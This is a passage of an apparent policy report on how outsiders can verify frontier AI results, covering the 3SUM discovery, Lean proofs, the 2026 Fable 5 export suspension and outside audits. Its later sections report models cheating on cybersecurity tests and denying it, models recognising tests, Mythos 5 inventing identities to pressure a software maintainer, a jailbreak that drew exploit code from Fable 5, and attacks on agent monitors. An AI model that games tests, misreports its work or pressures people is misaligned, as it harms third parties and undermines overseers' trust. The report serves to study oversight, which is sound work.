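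In mathematics, outsiders can usually read the whole result even when they can't use the model. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Anthropic model discovered. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and theorists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster. The new algorithm takes about *n* to the power of 1.9992. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save only about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous overhead would outweigh that saving. The result matters because computer scientists had used the old assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard.

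Anthropic gave the two authors the algorithm under a confidentiality agreement, along with access to the public version of Claude. So even these experts had the internal model's result but not the model itself. Other researchers have made discoveries with models that anyone can pay to use. In November, Scott Aaronson's blog described a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The algorithm's three human authors credited its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month.

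Companies have withheld more in cryptography than in any other area. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks, neither of which threatened any system in use. One was on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering as a standard. The other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model did the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

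The companies disclosed far less on 5 December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the weaknesses and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which can withstand quantum computers.

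Outsiders therefore cannot use these models or read what they found. There are still some reasons to believe the statement. Two competitors made it together, and the US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier when it urged a faster move to the newer standards. Both companies also now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules, which they would be unlikely to do over a trivial finding. But a bank cannot tell from this how serious the weaknesses are or which of its systems to replace first.

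Secrecy also makes it hard to establish what the government did. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputes reports that it requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government is overseeing these models, but the public can't judge how well.

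The companies also use AI for AI research. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate Claude's role. Claude's share of code is easier to measure but less informative, because engineers still direct and review the work and some code matters far more than the rest. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, also concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

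| Ability | Can outsiders use the model that did the work? | What can the public examine? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Approved organisations can; others get a version with more safeguards | Individual flaws, mostly after a fix |
| Mathematics and algorithms | Sometimes, but not the internal model that solved 3SUM | The full proof |
| Cryptography | Not the unreleased models behind the December findings | The July attacks, but not the December findings |
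| AI research | Released versions of Claude, but not internal models | The company's summary figures |

### Checking a flaw is easier than finding it

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data over a network, it keeps a list of the stretches that the other computer has not yet confirmed receiving. To crash the machine, a reply has to contain a position that is no later than the start of such a stretch but comes after the last point already confirmed. These conditions seem contradictory, but a position about two billion places away passes both tests because OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, and the subtraction overflows. Finding this flaw and several dozen others took a thousand runs of the model and cost just under $20,000. To check the flaw, a programmer only has to send such a reply and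 see whether the machine crashes.

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because these are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. When the team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. Rating a flaw's severity takes more judgment. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

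Even easy checks take time, and there are many possible flaws to check. In April, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them, partly because Anthropic had professionals confirm the most serious reports before sending them on. By September, Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had appeared in its public ledger, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Of all these findings, 202 had the status "fixed" and 245 "withdrawn". Garrity's employer sells data on software flaws, but the figures are Anthropic's own. A withdrawn report is not necessarily false, but the 26,153 findings are clearly not all confirmed flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect they may eventually have to relax human review, and promise to announce it if they do.

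Anthropic can't safely publish a flaw before its fix, so for some flaws it publishes a fingerprint of the report instead. This is a short string of characters calculated from the document, and nobody can feasibly write a different document that produces the same string. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the report is any good. The joint statement on cryptography doesn't include even a fingerprint. Adding one would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker and would have let outsiders check later whether the companies had changed their account.

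These checks also work only for flaws that the model reports, because a crash that proves one flaw exists can't rule out others. If a hospital scans its software with a company's model and gets a clean result, it is relying on the model to have searched thoroughly and reported honestly what it found.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematical proofs allow a stronger check, because a proof can establish that something never happens. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

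To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first has to define "even", for example by stating that a number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof starts with two even numbers, *i* + *i* and *j* + *j*, and has to supply a whole number that, added to itself, equals their sum. The number *i* + *j* works because (*i* + *i*) + (*j* + *j*) = (*i* + *j*) + (*i* + *j*), a rearrangement the proof also has to justify. If an AI model supplied *i* × *j* instead, the kernel would reject the proof, however convincing the model's explanation sounded.

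A hard theorem needs many more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model found the proof, or whether anyone could find it again. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, an internal Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of its main results. Anthropic published the Lean proof, so a sceptic can check it at home without using any of the company's models. Relying on a company's model to confirm the same company's discovery would normally be a poor arrangement, but the published proof makes that unnecessary, so Cotra's worry about needing Claude to protect ourselves from Claude doesn't apply here.

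People still have to trust the kernel. It could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study, and programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs. A careful user also looks for gaps, because Lean lets authors add their own axioms or leave a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. Lean can list any added axioms or placeholders that a theorem depends on.

Formal proofs used to be rare because translating a long argument into Lean could take specialists years. Anthropic reports that its November models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. As models improve, they produce proofs too difficult for people to find, but they can also formalise those proofs, which makes them easier to check.

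### What Lean leaves to people

Lean verifies that a proof is correct for the statement as written, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. The 3SUM result, for example, is about a computer that handles numbers of ordinary length. If the formal statement had accidentally allowed arithmetic on numbers of any length in a single step, a program could pack the whole list into one huge number, square it, and read off the sums of all the pairs at once. 3SUM would then be easy, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a result different from the intended one.

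In *some notes about anthropics new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes the same difficulty with the attacks Anthropic published in July. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is harder to check because it only speeds up an existing method. A Lean proof could help, but Green warns that such proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is worded, and that checking the wording often takes human experts.

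Reading a theorem's statement and definitions takes much less work than reading its proof. The model produced 16 million tokens of output in its search for the 3SUM algorithm, while the central claim can be stated in one sentence. But readers have to know the field well enough to notice a wrong definition. They also have to notice which results the Lean proof covers. It includes the main theorems on 3SUM and shortest paths but not, for instance, the version for lists of real numbers, so readers have to follow the ordinary written proof for that version.

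People also have to work out what a result means for other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams sort related problems into those that now have faster algorithms, those that have only lost the evidence that they were hard, and those that the discovery doesn't affect. Deciding whether any three points in a given set in the plane lie on one line is in the second group. The old assumption implied that no method could be much faster than the known one, and now nobody knows whether that's true. A checker could confirm each logical link between the problems, but specialists chose which links were worth including.

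### Experts working alongside the model

The 3SUM paper shows that human expertise can remain useful after a model has made the central discovery. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it found the algorithm instead, without further human input. The authors then worked to understand it. They had previously tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

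The model had also connected the new algorithm to the well-known problems in its own way. The authors replaced this with connections that other researchers had published, which tied the discovery more closely to existing work. They developed a version of the algorithm that answers questions one at a time as they arrive, and used it to refute three further conjectures. With Claude's help they also generated slightly faster algorithms, but left them out because they were much more complicated. They wrote the central argument so that non-specialists could follow it.

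This work helps oversight in a way that a Lean certificate doesn't, because someone who understands why the algorithm works can judge where else the idea might apply and might notice an odd claim about it from a later model. Lean can certify a proof that no human understands, which is enough to rely on the theorem but not to direct further research.

Both authors, however, became experts before models could make such discoveries, so their success doesn't show that people who train with these models will acquire the same judgment. They also used Claude for writing and checking details, and they could work on the algorithm only because Anthropic chose to share it with them. Outside experts had no such opportunity with the weaknesses the companies reported in December.

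### Work without a reliable check

Most work that people hand to AI has no equivalent of Lean. A doctor might ask a model whether a frail patient should have an operation. If the patient has it and dies, nobody can find out what would have happened without it. A hospital can compare results across many patients, but that takes years, and someone has to judge which patients are comparable. Doctors still need their own medical skill to catch a bad recommendation before it does harm.

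Policy advice is even harder to check. A finance ministry can't run the same year twice with different taxes, and voters who agree on a forecast may disagree about which outcome is better. Officials can usefully check a model's arithmetic and look up its sources, but a memo that passes these checks can still leave out the option the minister should have chosen.

Some AI research is easy to check and some is hard. A team can measure whether a new training method makes a model faster or raises its score on a test. It can't prove in Lean that the model will be honest in untested situations, partly because nobody knows how to state that claim precisely. The 26% figure for research that Claude led at Anthropic doesn't show how much of that work was easy to check.

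Much ordinary software is in a similar position. Programmers usually test a program on examples, which catches only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. They can instead prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone who knows the job must write or at least approve the specification. The specification for AccComp's accounting program would have included the depreciation rules, which the accountants responsible for the figures had forgotten.

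## Cases in which access to a model was cut off or refused

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. Other organisations have lost access to a model, or never got it, because of a dispute with the supplier, a technical fault or a company's decision to limit a release. How much losing or being refused access matters depends on who made the decision, how much warning people had, what they could use instead, how long they had to wait and whether anyone could appeal.

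### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday 9 June and released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in some programs and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive, according to *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

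From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model. This covered anyone without US citizenship or permanent residence, including people living in America and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out its American customers as well. A future order might affect only foreigners, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to allow it to collect citizenship data. HSF Kramer presumes the change was an effort to comply.

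Customers kept every older Claude model, including Opus 4.8, which had come out less than two weeks before Fable 5.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger of Amazon's finding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared what the technique unlocked to a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all could write the same exploit.

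Those tests support Anthropic's view of this finding, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that existing models could do what the Amazon report described. But the tests don't show that the government was wrong to worry about the next bypass. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

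Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter without the review by other departments that an export licence normally involves. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't require that review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so one of Anthropic's suppliers helped to set off the shutdown without withdrawing any of its own services.

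The government relaxed the order in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

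Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a newly trained filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new filter also catches more harmless coding requests than the old one. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the filter only recognises a type of request, and the underlying model can still find the flaws.

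### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls usually cover things that leave the country, such as chips or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. If providing this access counts as an export, the Commerce Department can cut off foreign users of any American model it considers dangerous enough.

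The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. According to another law firm's briefing, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied it to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

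The department could argue that access to a model is almost as good as the model itself, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't bring a model under the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. It compares distillation with reverse engineering ordinary software. The rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from one to its source code.

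Rozenshtein found the government's position at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as those explaining how to carry out a cyberattack, might be controlled information. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the letter restricts the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer.

The dispute ended without a court deciding the question. Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a Californian company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, has Canadian developers who work in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from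 Legion's lawyers, confirms that the company dropped the case after access returned.

HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in this position may get faster results by cooperating than by suing. That is reasonable advice for a company losing money every day, but it also means the government could issue a similar letter without knowing whether the first was lawful. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind them.

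### What users lost

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied how the suspension affected programmers. Anthropic's programming tool can record which model helped with a piece of code, so Hua could follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the three days before the order, 82% of the changes they proposed with Claude's help named Fable 5. During the suspension, that share fell to about 1%, and 75% named Opus 4.8.

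On GitHub, a proposed change becomes part of a project when someone merges it. Hua compared how the share of proposals merged within a week changed for these developers and for 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. When Hua compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, two periods in which nobody had the model, the difference was 2.6 points, so an effect of 1.4 points is well within the noise. The developers also kept up their pace during the suspension, making 5.0 proposals a day each, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after the suspension.

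Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. If so, they could replace Fable 5 immediately for everyday work. But the measure would miss many differences in quality. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, the developer who submitted the proposal also merged it 95% of the time, and about 93% of the Fable 5 users' proposals had been merged within a week even before the model came out. A developer who accepted slightly worse code from Opus 4.8 would look just as productive.

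A bigger limitation is that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody had time to forget how to work without it or to build procedures around it, as AccComp's accountants had done with their software over years. Hua's study measures the effect of going back one version while keeping the same provider and tools. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades of Claude and found that they made no clear difference to the merge rate, so it is not surprising that going back a version did little visible harm.

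Only 27% of the developers' proposals named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned. Some developers may have found they didn't need it. But Anthropic had also capped how much of a subscription customers could use on it, and some developers may have disliked the new filter.

To switch models, companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find every program that called it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check a substitute against their contracts, testing procedures and industry rules before using it. Nobody appears to have recorded how many companies did this or how long it took.

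*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports the British MP Al Carns's statement that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but does not report how many used it or what work stopped. Legion's claim of existential harm also calls for some caution, because its Canadian developers could still use Opus 4.8 and the competitors it feared losing ground to had lost Fable 5 too.

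The clearest loss for oversight was at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It was evaluating the models when the order took effect and lost access along with everyone else.

In an earlier case, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared developers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and, according to Hua's summary, found no change in experienced developers' overall output. *Beyond Code* (2025) objects that their study covers only the immediate aftermath, whereas software projects go through long cycles of design, coding and testing. AI also did much less of a programmer's work in 2023 than three years later.

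### Reactions in other countries

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared the suspension to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. He blamed no one, and called it "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models" (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The comparison would fit better if many organisations had lost the same model with nothing to replace it, but in June they still had Opus 4.8 and the models of Anthropic's competitors.

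Several European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington could cut off their countries' access. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and allows that the security concern may have been legitimate. Americans lost the models too, which supports him, but a European hospital that loses a model has the same problem whether or not anyone meant to harm it. Nationality did matter when access was restored. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

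### European agencies and Mythos

European governments had already found out in April that they might not get a model at all. Anthropic's main partners for Claude Mythos Preview were 12 American technology companies. Soon after Anthropic announced the model, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Union's AI Office was in contact with the company but did not answer when asked whether it had access.

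Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tested Mythos Preview and published an assessment within days of the announcement. It judged the model a significant advance, but could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office was larger, with over 125 staff, but had struggled to fill senior posts because its pay scales were rigid and hiring took months. The Decoder concludes that Europe lacked an institution that could work with the company at the same technical level, and that overregulation was not the main reason.

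Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, because a model that finds security flaws will help attackers as well as defenders. But European agencies had to decide how urgently to protect their countries' systems without being able to measure the threat, and they had nobody to appeal to. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, pointed out that binding duties would have applied if the model had been on the European market. However, EU guidelines treat some internal uses of a model as putting it on the market, and the European Commission was still examining what the law required.

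The British institute got access to Mythos because of its expertise, but found in June that this didn't guarantee it could keep that access. By then, Anthropic was no longer the only one deciding who could use the model. In early July, the company was still working with the US government on extending access to partners in other countries.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, a few months before the export order, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government had used Claude in classified systems for years. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it, with up to six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to EFF, a digital-rights group that urged a court to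 block the sanctions, the label effectively barred agencies and government contractors from doing business with the company.

The government argued that laws and elected officials should decide what the armed forces do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. A commander also can't plan an operation around a tool if its maker may object halfway through. Anthropic argued that current AI is too unreliable to control weapons without a person involved, and that it makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate.

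Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated forces could replace soldiers who are able to refuse an order. If that happens, a supplier's refusal to provide its AI might replace some of the lost restraint. It would be a weak replacement because voters can't remove the company executives who decide. It would also restrain a government only if other suppliers refused too, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks soon after Anthropic's talks failed.

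The government seems to have found it harder to stop using Claude than to order others to stop. It gave its own agencies up to six months to do so, but in June it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order. The Next Web reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, continued to use Mythos. The agency may have had no adequate substitute, or officials may simply have thought the model too useful to give up.

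Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, a judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while that case continued. Neither ruling settled the dispute, and in the middle of the year HSF Kramer expected the litigation to finish in late summer or autumn.

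Anthropic got a judge to intervene within about a month, so a company with money and lawyers can challenge a government that cuts it off. But Anthropic had reasons to avoid a second fight in June. Bove notes that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open conflict with the administration could have obstructed.

### Models held back before release

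A company can also limit access to a model before customers rely on it. Anthropic did this on its own initiative with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI planned something similar for Astra. In June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, then released the model more widely in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

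Stopping a model is least disruptive before its release, because customers don't use it yet. A government or company that finds a problem at that point doesn't have to weigh it against breaking software that hospitals or banks rely on.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company or the government decided to hold back a model. An executive order of 2 June invites companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and describes this as voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow that route. A company that delays a release after such a warning can truthfully call the delay voluntary. OpenAI disclosed the government's request, but nothing in the order, as HSF Kramer's briefing describes it, required it to.

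### A failure at a shared supplier

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to carry and protect their traffic, disrupted services around the world for several hours, including ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who kept Claude as a fallback for ChatGPT could have lost access to both, even though the models themselves had not failed. Figures on computing power or spending on models would not have revealed this shared weakness, because Cloudflare is neither a leading model provider nor one of the companies that own most AI chips.

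*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) cites that outage as a reason to study what happens when people lose access to AI. Its researchers had knowledge workers go without language models for four days, keep diaries and then give interviews. This method can show where people notice their reliance, but it is less informative about an emergency because participants in a planned study may be able to postpone the work they find hardest.

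### Losses that have not happened yet

| Case | Who decided | Notice | What stopped | Substitute | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | 90 minutes | Both models, worldwide | Opus 4.8 and competitors' models | 19 days for Fable 5 | US courts, but no ruling |
| Mythos in Europe, from April 2026 | Anthropic, and later the US government too | Not applicable | Nothing in use, but most agencies couldn't test the model | Britain's published assessment | At least until early July for some partners | None |
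| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | The US government, after Anthropic refused its terms | Up to six months | Government use, in part | Other providers' models | Unresolved in mid-2026 | US courts, with conflicting early rulings |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Before general release | The public launch | Earlier models | Some weeks | No formal route |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Nobody | None | ChatGPT, Claude and many other services | Services that didn't use Cloudflare | Hours | None |

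The April case in Europe was the only one in which the provider alone decided to deny access. A provider's promise to keep a model available therefore protects a customer against just one of the possible causes. A contract with the provider could not have stopped the Commerce Department in Anthropic's case or repaired Cloudflare in OpenAI's.

The June order also shows that at least one government can stop a frontier model within hours, even if it can't easily prove that it should. It showed other governments that another government could do so without consulting them. Obeying the order caused little disruption, partly because Opus 4.8 remained available. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have forced customers to change provider, and one covering every American provider would have left foreign customers with open-weight models, the few providers based elsewhere, or their own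 staff.

None of these cases shows how an organisation would manage if it lost every comparable model for months. They are also only the cases that became public, and a company whose work deteriorated after it lost a model would have little reason to announce it and might not know yet. AccComp's clients and the tax agency began asking questions only some months after the firm gave up its software, so a 19-day suspension is too short to expose that kind of failure.

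The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), an opinion article by Roy Ka-Wei Lee, proposes that public services give routine questions to a small model run locally, complex cases to a frontier model and sensitive decisions to human officers. Lee thinks such a service could lose the frontier model without collapsing, though it might become slower or do less. A public service could test this before a real loss by switching off the frontier model for a week and counting how many complex cases its officers and the smaller model still got right.

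## What outside audits of closed models have established

Outside auditors learned a lot in 2026 about what the leading closed models can do, but had less success establishing that they are safe. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that has examined Anthropic most closely, has more than once agreed with the company that the current risk is low, while finding the company's evidence too weak to show it.

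### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to study a model's weights and the company's records as well as ask the model questions.

An auditor with question-and-answer access sends prompts and reads the replies, as a customer does. One success proves that the model can do a task, such as writing a working exploit. A failure proves much less, because a better prompt might have worked, or the model might have refused a task it could do.

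An auditor with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, which gives a better idea of what it could do for someone who stole it. The auditor can also study the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. These might show that the model has recognised a test even if its answer doesn't mention it, though researchers can so far interpret them only in part.

Training records, internal logs and interviews with staff provide evidence about the company as well as the model. They can show whether the company ran the tests it described and how the model behaved while the company's engineers used it for months.

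| What the auditor can use | A claim this can support | A claim it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The model can break into this test network | The model has no hidden abilities |
| Weights and internal activity | The model still can't do this task after retraining meant to bring the ability out | The company follows its own safety rules |
| Training records, staff and internal logs | The company ran the tests it described | The model will behave equally well in new situations |

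The extra access that METR has described since then consists mostly of records, staff time and internal systems. In 2025 Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own agents. The outsiders found new weaknesses at both companies. OpenAI reports that it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not checked the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its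 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

A check before a model's release can be much less extensive. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, during which it could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. METR called the result a preliminary assessment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

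### What a clean test result rules out

If a model passes all 10,000 of an auditor's independent tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.03%. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.03% and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians approximate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of tests.

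A failure rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The auditor would need about 300 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure in 100 million uses.

Even this modest guarantee assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one use in 1,000 gives the model a chance to do serious harm, for example because it has access to a hospital's live systems. A representative set of 10,000 tests would include only about ten such cases. If the model passed all ten, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 26%. Auditors can run extra tests on dangerous situations, but only if they know in advance which situations are dangerous.

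The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, running more tests will still mislead the auditor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A score that counts cheating as success overstates the model's skill, and auditors who rely on the model's own account of what it did may not notice.

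In another of the institute's tests, in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. It tried to get malicious code into real software and, as Bot Mutiny reports, invented identities to pressure the software's maintainer. The institute has found no evidence of harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave bad reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

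Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss such behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nobody was real, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation during a test could make the same mistake in real use. They found similar results in models from other providers.

An audit also covers only the version the auditor tested, which may differ from the one on sale. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new filter that blocked some harmless requests, so earlier test results no longer matched the product exactly. Customers who rely on an audit need to know which version it covered and what the provider has changed since.

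### A government test of GPT-6.2 Astra

An audit can reach a much firmer conclusion when it tests for an ability. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The model therefore had to find a weakness the designers had not intended.

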